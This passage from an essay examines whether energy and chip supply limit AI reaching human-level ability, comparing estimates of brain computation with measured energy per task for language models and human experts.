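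Their case that energy matters rests on a high estimate of the brain's computation, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The estimate includes a factor of about 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons and another of 100 for the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. At the upper figure, one artificial mind would need a million H100s drawing 1.4 gigawatts. The electricity would cost about $100,000 an hour, but renting the chips would cost more, about $2.5 million an hour. A hundred million such minds would draw about as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

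Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider four ways to close the gap. They think cheaper energy would require nuclear fusion and has less than a 1% chance of being enough. They also give less than a 1% chance to transistors that use far less energy, because at room temperature cutting a transistor's leakage tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts. Better circuit design might narrow the gap by a factor of 10 to 100. The fourth way is to write programs that need far less computation than the brain, and they are 99% sure that this will be the reason if AI does reach human cost by 2043. So although their paper treats energy as a severe obstacle, it concludes that the outcome depends on software.

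They assumed that by 2038 chips would be 100 times as energy-efficient as the H100, which means efficiency would have to double about every 2.3 years. So far, from the H100 to Rubin, the rated efficiency of Nvidia's chips has improved at that pace in FP8 but far more slowly in FP16.

Their estimates of chip supply show how long it could take to overcome that limit. They thought Nvidia was making about a million A100s a year in early 2023, from roughly 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from). At 50 processors per wafer, the 100 million H100s for the 10^22 target would take 2 million wafers, or 100 years of production at that rate. Supply has grown quickly since, and the Abilene site alone was due to hold the equivalent of a million H100s by November 2026. But an order too large for existing factories has to wait for new ones, which take three to five years to build. Even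 a large power transformer takes only about two and a half years, so a builder who needed a new chip factory would probably get the electricity first.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 shows that money doesn't shorten such waits by much. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, and demand recovered sooner than they expected. In 2021 alone, they lost an estimated 11 million vehicles of production and $210 billion in revenue to the shortage. The chip industry still took about three years to catch up, although car chips are a small part of its market and don't need its most advanced factories.

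### Whether AI has to match the brain's operation count

All three arguments weaken if a machine can do a person's work without performing the brain's operations. Researchers have begun to measure how much energy AI uses per task, which allows a direct but rough comparison with people.

*More than MACs* (2025) compares language models with human speech. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Language models on Nvidia's H100 or B100 used clearly less per word, at two tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per word. The result depends on what is counted. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,220 joules, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Such an answer has 250 to 500 tokens, so on this wider count the models use 5 to 10 joules per word, about the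 same as people.

Zeinali and colleagues' measurements cover more demanding work. Their 220 tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing accounts, reports, engineering designs and code. A separate AI model counted each result as a success if it was at least as good as a human expert's. GLM 5.2 took about 23 minutes per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time, counting failures as zero. Averaged over all attempts, the successful work would therefore have taken experts between 1.6 and 2 hours.

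| Energy for that work | Joules |
|---|---|
| Expert's brain, at 20 watts | 118,000 to 145,000 |
| GLM 5.2, including failed attempts | 430,000 |
| Expert's whole resting body, at 83 watts | 490,000 to 600,000 |

GLM 5.2 used three to four times as much energy as the expert's brain, but less than the expert's body. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, saved about two-thirds as much time as GLM 5.2 using 97,000 joules, only slightly more than a brain would have used. GLM 5.2 accounted for an average of 316 watts while it worked. Simulating a brain's spike traffic would take megawatts, so on these tasks GLM 5.2 avoids nearly all the computation that makes copying a brain take so much power.

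*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that, on tasks that both AI agents and people completed, the agents took 88% less time, and open-source agents cost $0.94 to $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for people. At that speed, an agent uses less energy on a task than a person's brain only if it draws less than about 170 watts.

Several things make all these comparisons uncertain:

- **Where the measurement stops.** Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for its median text prompt, or 0.10 if it counted only the active accelerators. Zeinali and colleagues left out cooling, which would add perhaps 20%. Most of these figures also exclude training, which a company spreads over every copy of a model, while each person has to learn separately.
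- **Which human energy to use.** A person's brain can't work without a body, and people also heat their homes and travel to work. Including more of this favours the machine.
- **What counts as finished.** In one test described in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), a 4-bit version of a model used less energy per token than the 8-bit version but more per completed task. Energy per operation can therefore mislead about energy per result.
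- **Who judges the work.** Zeinali and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. When they compared GLM 5.2 with experts who were themselves using AI, the time it saved per joule fell by 65%.

The estimates for long tasks are the least certain. Bahi estimates that a coding agent uses 150 watt-hours on one job, enough to run a brain for seven and a half hours, but the range is 60 to 290 watt-hours and the figure comes from a single source. The estimate depends on how much energy the agent uses to reread earlier text, which no provider discloses.

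Stiefel and Coggan would not accept any of this as evidence, because they exclude AI's successes in limited domains and insist that equal intelligence means replicating the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. Tasks from 44 occupations cover a much broader domain than chess, but they are still well-defined jobs with the files supplied, and a person has to choose them and often check the result. The measurements therefore refute the claim that a machine needs megawatts to do useful mental work, but they don't show how much computation it would need to do everything a brain does.

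Power matters far more when people want many copies. Bahi begins by calling electricity a binding constraint on AI, and the calculations that follow are about widespread use. If a billion people each gave coding agents ten tasks a day and also asked for twenty short answers, the average power draw would be about 63 gigawatts, almost as much as the projected average for all the world's data centres in 2026.
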